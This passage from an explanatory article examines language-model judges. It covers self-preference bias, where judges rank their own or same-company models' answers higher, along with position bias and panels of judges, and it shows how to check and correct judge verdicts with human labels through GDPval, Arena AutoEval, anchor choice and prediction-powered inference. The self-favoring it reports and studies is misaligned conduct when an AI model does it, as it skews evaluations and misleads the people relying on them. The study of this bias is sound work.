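| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5's gap was only moderate, but it had little room to be larger because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. Scores can give a different impression from ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra, which was probably a strict scorer, gave its own answers 0.75 points less out of 5 than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition.

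Judges also favored answers by the other model from their own company. Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. If every judge and answer counts equally, this average and the 1.22 above imply a boost of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for the other model's, which suggests that preferences shared by a company's models explain much of the effect. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear whether the judges overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them.

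### What the self-preference results establish

Some tests have found no self-preference. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels from the story ingredients, most judges scored their own sets higher, but the other judges also gave good sets high scores. After they controlled for this and excluded two judges that used little of the scale, the effect fell to 0.003 points. GPT-OSS-120b, which wrote some of Zarei and colleagues' summaries, didn't favor its own overall. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also reports that judges from three model families showed no detectable preference for their own family, after using human scores to control for quality.

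These studies show that how often a judge chooses its own responses is a poor measure of bias, because much of that preference comes from its responses being better or from its trouble with hard questions. After accounting for both factors, some judges still favor their own responses, while others are biased against them. The size of the effect depends on the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't reuse a correction from another study.

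The results from unlabeled responses don't prove that judges favor a response because they wrote it. The same preferences may shape both a model's writing and its judgments. Either way, this is a problem for someone choosing a model to advise parents, because the judge gives its own model an advantage that parents might not agree with.

### Whether judges favor predictable text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), proposes that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign high probability. Chat models assign much higher probability to their own text than to human text, so this would lead them to favor their own responses. If the proposal is right, a model judge ranks responses partly by likelihood, and its rankings are subject to the problems that likelihood has on open-ended tasks.

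The main evidence that language model judges favor text because it is predictable, described by Ansari and colleagues, is that judges rated low-perplexity responses higher than people did. This is only a correlation, and predictable text may also have other features that judges score higher than people do, such as tidy formatting.

Chae and colleagues argue against the explanation that judges favor their own output because it is familiar. Each model had recognizable habits in choosing story ingredients, so its own sets should have seemed familiar, but judges didn't favor their own sets when these were unlabeled. The labels also changed scores for identical sets, which familiarity can't explain. However, the models hadn't written any of the sentences, and the team didn't measure perplexity, so predictability may still matter when models judge text they wrote themselves.

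A competing explanation is that judges favor their own writing because they recognize it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that self-preference in fine-tuned models rose with their ability to recognize their own text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. This fits either explanation, because unusual synonyms make text both harder to recognize and less predictable. When Mahbub and Feng removed stylistic differences more thoroughly, self-preference returned, so wording can't be the whole cause.

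A better test would use pairs of paraphrases written by a third model that are equal in quality but differ in how predictable they are to the judge. If the judge chose the more predictable one, it couldn't be because it recognized its own writing.

### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. When the judge picks a different winner each time, Soumik records a tie, as do Chen, Wei and colleagues. When it picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other, Soumik records a tie, while Chen, Wei and colleagues keep the winner.

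Swapping the order of the responses prevents a model from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't show which response is better. It can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge's verdict changes with the order on 40% of pairs, and one model wins 70% of the rest. If each inconsistent pair counts as half a win, that model's win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges call a tie, by itself, often made them less consistent. When the judges compared summaries on overall quality, the option increased disagreement between the two orders of presentation in six of eight settings, partly because a judge would pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 became less consistent even though it almost never called a tie.

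### Judging one quality at a time

Judging accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately should make it harder for one attractive feature to decide the verdict. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better response on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with a strong bias. However, the baseline scored each response on its own, so some of the improvement may come from comparing responses directly.

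Judging criteria separately can also make position bias worse. When Zarei and colleagues' judges had to pick the better of two summaries on each of four criteria, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict more often in seven of eight settings. One likely reason is that two summaries may be equally fluent, so the judge has only their position to choose by.

Disagreement fell by 44% to 65% in all eight settings when the judges wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion before comparing them and could also call a tie. But the judges then chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie in both orders in more than half. An evaluator would therefore need many more pairs to rank the models.

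It is less clear whether reasoning before giving a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with votes for other models' wrong answers, they found little evidence that reasoning helped.

### Using several judges

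Using a panel of different judges reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. When all eight of Ansari and colleagues' models rank the answers, each casts only one of the eight votes on its own answers, but that vote can still affect the result. In the panel's overall ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average place of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's rankings of its own answers, the averages are about 4.7 for Sol and about 4.5 for Sonnet, which puts Sonnet ahead.

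It is better to exclude all judges from the same family as the model being evaluated, since judges also favor other models in their family. But even a judge from another company may not be independent. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favor related student models, which developers train on another model's output. If a company trains its model on Claude's responses, a Claude judge may favor that model.

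Panels also can't remove a bias that most of their members share. A panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash would tend to favor padded responses, because all three did in Soumik's test. More judges with the same preference would make the verdict more consistent, but someone would still have to ask parents whether they wanted the longer response.

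## Checking and correcting a model judge with human labels

Evaluators check a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on a sample of the same responses. They can also use a few hundred of these human labels to correct the win rate calculated from the judge's verdicts on thousands of responses that no person has read.

### Three meanings of "matches human judgment"

When evaluators report that a judge matches human judgment, they may mean that the judge agrees with people on single items, ranks models in the same order as people do, or gives correct verdicts. A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another.

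Suppose people compare four models' responses with those of the same opponent, and two model judges repeat the comparisons. The first judge gets a random 30% of the verdicts wrong. The second always agrees with people about models A, B and C, but for model D it changes 12 of every 100 comparisons from losses to wins.

| Model | Win rate, people | Win rate, first judge | Win rate, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
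| A | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 45% | 48% | 57% |

The first judge has an error rate of 30% and the second 3%, yet only the first ranks the models correctly. Its random errors turn a true win rate w into 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w, which is still higher for better models. The gaps between models shrink to 40% of their true size, so detecting them takes about six times as many comparisons. The second judge's errors all favor model D and move it from last place to second. A judge with a strong preference for its own outputs could raise its own model's rank in the same way.

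Neither comparison with people shows whether the judge's verdicts are right. Parents and a judge could agree completely in preferring a cheerful response that wrongly recommends ibuprofen for a child with chickenpox.

### Agreement on single items in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured item-level agreement on professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task takes an experienced professional about seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, professionals in the relevant occupation ranked unlabeled work by models and by another professional. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

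Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. For each piece of work,

agreement = average of 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|.

Agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between two experts. Ties inflate both figures because a tie earns half credit against any other verdict, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

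The five-point difference may also make the grader look closer to an expert than it is. If there were no ties, every comparison were equally hard, and everyone's errors were independent, two experts who agreed 70.8% of the time would each match the verdict of a very large panel 82% of the time. The grader would match it only 74% of the time.

The grader did worst, relative to the experts, on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the agreement figures because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when a task required internet access. They still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

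Another item-level test replaces one human rater with a model and checks whether agreement within the group falls. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) did this with 631 German students' responses in economics and medicine. With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement stayed the same or improved on 91 of 103 grading criteria. But they tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so the best result may be partly due to chance. They conclude that validation against human ratings is still necessary.

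### How evaluators use GDPval now

OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score for its GPT-6 Astra model, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. Other evaluators still use GDPval's public tasks, usually with model judges instead of the professionals.

The best-known version is GDPval-AA, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It compares models only with each other, so its scores don't show whether any of their work is as good as a professional's. One of three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, judges each comparison, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped GDPval-AA from its main index in version 5.0 but still publishes the results separately. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857 and Kimi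 K3.1 Pro third with 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of at least 25 points, so the scores don't reliably rank the top three.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, also compares AI output with professionals' work but uses a cheap model judge. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%. All 32 also involved the same model, GLM 5.2, so they don't show whether the judge is biased for or against other models.

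### Agreement on rankings in Arena's AutoEval

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's Arena score in under an hour, before enough people have voted. Its judge is a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. AutoEval works in four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts and responses from its live battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its responses take the place of one side's.
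3. The reward model scores both responses, and the difference becomes a fractional vote. With the standard formula, a response that scores 1 point higher gets 73% of the vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other models and calculates scores in the usual way.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. These scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. In a separate test on more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when the gap was over 15. Neither AutoEval nor human votes could reliably separate models within 5 points of each other.

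A 10-point gap means the better model wins only about 51.4% of its battles, so knowing only which model is better lets you predict a single vote little better than chance. AutoEval can still detect such a gap because many errors on single items cancel out over a large number of prompts.

A rank correlation can also be high when a judge can't distinguish the models people most want to compare, since most pairs in a long list are far apart. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* gave a striking example in 2024. MT-Bench's ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 91.3% with Chatbot Arena's. LMSYS then looked only at pairs that Arena could separate with confidence. A benchmark got 1 point for confidently agreeing about a pair, −1 for confidently disagreeing, and 0 if it couldn't separate the two models. MT-Bench's average was just 26.1%. (The text gives 22.6%, which the results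 table lists as the share of pairs that MT-Bench could separate.)

AutoEval's results by size of the gap between models are therefore more useful than its overall correlation. On Arena's November leaderboard, the top two models were only 7 points apart, and the top fifteen were within 34 points of each other. AutoEval could help a company shortlist models, as Arena suggests, but it couldn't reliably pick the best model from the shortlist.

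Arena ran this test itself, and because it sells evaluations, it has a commercial interest in showing that a fast automatic version works. The test also measures how well AutoEval predicts voters' preferences, not whether the responses they prefer are correct. If AutoEval predicted those preferences perfectly, it would repeat voters' mistakes, including any failure to notice factual errors.

### How a fixed opponent changes the ranking

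AutoEval compares a new model with many others, but many judged benchmarks compare every model with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor. With 22 models, using an anchor takes 21 judgments per request, while comparing every pair takes 231.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor affects model rankings. Five judges compared all pairs of 22 models on the 750 requests in Arena-Hard-v2.0. For each judge, the team ranked the models using all the comparisons, then using only those against a single anchor model. They measured agreement between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

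These are the results for four anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Anchor | Tau with the judge's full ranking | Tau with Arena's human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

Using Gemma as the anchor put about 5 of the 231 model pairs in the opposite order from the judge's full ranking. Using o3, the strongest of the 22 models, reversed about 21. Very weak anchors such as Llama 4 Maverick also did badly, and models near the middle did best.

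A strong anchor is a problem because most models lose to it. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons were little help in ranking the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a request informative about two models if the two models get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of requests were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with the best anchor, o3 Mini.

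The choice of anchor also affects how many requests a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a benchmark needs 617 informative requests. That means 1,012 requests in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard-v2.0 has only 750.

More requests won't help if preferences form a cycle. Suppose the checklist is the anchor in the earlier example with three parents. The fuller fever response beats it in two-thirds of comparisons and the brief one in only a third. The benchmark ranks the fuller response higher, although two of the three parents prefer the brief one.

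Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked anchor for leaderboards, and direct comparisons when there are three models or fewer. A clinic deciding whether to replace its current model should compare candidates against that model. A good anchor can't correct the judge's own errors, though. With Gemma as the anchor, the ranking matched the judge's full ranking almost perfectly, but about a quarter of the model pairs were still in the opposite order from Arena's human ranking.

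Changing the judge can greatly affect how well a benchmark agrees with human preferences. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge for the original Arena-Hard, the benchmark's agreement score with Chatbot Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7%.

### When judges agree with one another

Without human labels, an evaluator can use agreement among several judges as evidence that a verdict is right if the judges' errors are independent. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, all three will agree on 37% of comparisons, and their shared verdict will be right in 93% of those cases. But if the judges always make the same errors, they will agree every time and still be right only 70% of the time.

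*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that judges' errors overlap heavily. The study tested three fast language models and two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. The judges assessed 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels.

On all seven sets of responses that people had rated mostly on graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, weighted kappa averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Larger models from the same companies also repeated these errors.

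Some of the disagreement between the judges and the human labels may come from the labels. Most judges gave lower ratings than people did on average, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state. The judges' shared verdicts may therefore sometimes be defensible, but their agreement alone can't show whether they are right or all making the same mistake.

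### Correcting a win rate with a few human labels

Even a biased judge can be useful if an evaluator measures its bias. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this by combining many judge verdicts with a small number of human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023.

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 2,000 requests and reports a 70% win rate for the new model. On another 200 requests, chosen at random from the same source, the evaluator collects both the judge's verdicts and people's. The judge gives the new model a 72% win rate on these, while people give it 63%. The judge is therefore 9 points too generous on the labeled requests, and the corrected estimate is

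70% − (72% − 63%) = 61%.

The estimate is lower than the 63% that people reported because the judge's win rate was 2 points higher on the labeled requests than on the others. This suggests that the labeled sample happened to favor the new model slightly.

The corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. If the long-run win rate is p under the judge's labels and θ under human labels, the first term averages p and the correction averages p − θ, so the estimate averages p − (p − θ) = θ.

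### How precise the corrected estimate is

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance of the estimate. If d is the share of requests on which the judge and people disagree, it can be written as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m,

where n is the number of unlabeled requests and m the number of labeled ones. The first part comes from the judge's verdicts on the unlabeled requests, and the second comes from estimating its bias.

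Suppose the judge and people agree on 170 of the 200 labeled requests, so d is 0.15. The first part is 0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000 = 0.000105, and the second is (0.15 − 0.09²) / 200 = 0.00071. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 67%. The uncorrected judge has a much narrower interval, 68% to 72%, but it is centered on 70%, which includes the judge's bias.

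The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.4 points, so adding the judge's verdicts reduces the error as much as nearly 90 more human labels would. Even unlimited judge verdicts would only bring the standard error down to 2.7 points, while doubling the human labels to 400 would reduce it to 2.1.

With a worse judge, the correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. In this example, that happens when the judge and people agree on less than about 78% of requests. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

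estimate = 63% + λ × (70% − 72%).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The evaluator estimates the best weight from the data. These are the results for judges of different quality, with the same win rates in each case:

| Agreement with people | Standard error, PPI | Best weight λ | Estimate, PPI++ | Standard error, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.6 points | 0.43 | 62.1% | 3.1 points |
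| 85% | 2.9 points | 0.66 | 61.7% | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 2.4 points | 0.77 | 61.5% | 2.2 points |

With enough data, PPI++ is at least as precise as using the human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also evaluated nine statistical tests with PPI corrections in about 3.7 million simulated trials where no real difference existed. The tests reported false differences no more often than intended, even when several judge biases occurred together.

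### When the correction fails

These guarantees depend on the labeled requests being a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about. Suppose people label only short responses because they are quicker to read. If the judge overstates the win rate by 9 points on short responses but by only 3 points overall, its estimate of 70% will be corrected to 61% when the true win rate is 67%. Labeling more short responses would make the corrected estimate more precise but would not remove the 6-point error.

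An evaluator also has to keep the judge and its prompt the same after collecting human labels, because the correction may not apply to a changed judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts can depend heavily on the examples in its prompt. The judge in that study decided whether to accept answers to questions about videos. When most of the example answers in its prompt were labeled "Yes", it accepted far more answers than people did, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. Labeling most of the examples "No" had no comparable effect.

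For the same reason, a correction for one model may not work for another. If the judge favors responses from its own family by 9 points and scores others fairly, subtracting 9 points from every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Each model needs its own labeled responses, which makes correcting a long leaderboard expensive.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a finding that PPI can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. That is a bare minimum, since 15 labels and 85% agreement would give a standard error of almost 10 points in the example.

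The evaluator also shouldn't use the same labels both to improve the judge and to measure its bias. If the evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge does well on 200 labeled requests, the judge will probably show less bias on those requests than on new ones.

PPI corrects the average without changing individual verdicts, so a clinic couldn't use it to decide whether to send a particular response to a parent. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts the judge's probabilities after the judge produces them. It aims to make them match people's choices within many overlapping groups of comparisons, such as those in which one response is much longer or comes from the judge's own model family. In its tests, this reduced bias and improved predictions of which response people would choose.

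Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If parents supply the 200 labels, 61% estimates how often parents would prefer the new model's responses. The clinic would need labels from doctors to estimate how often the new model's medical advice is better.
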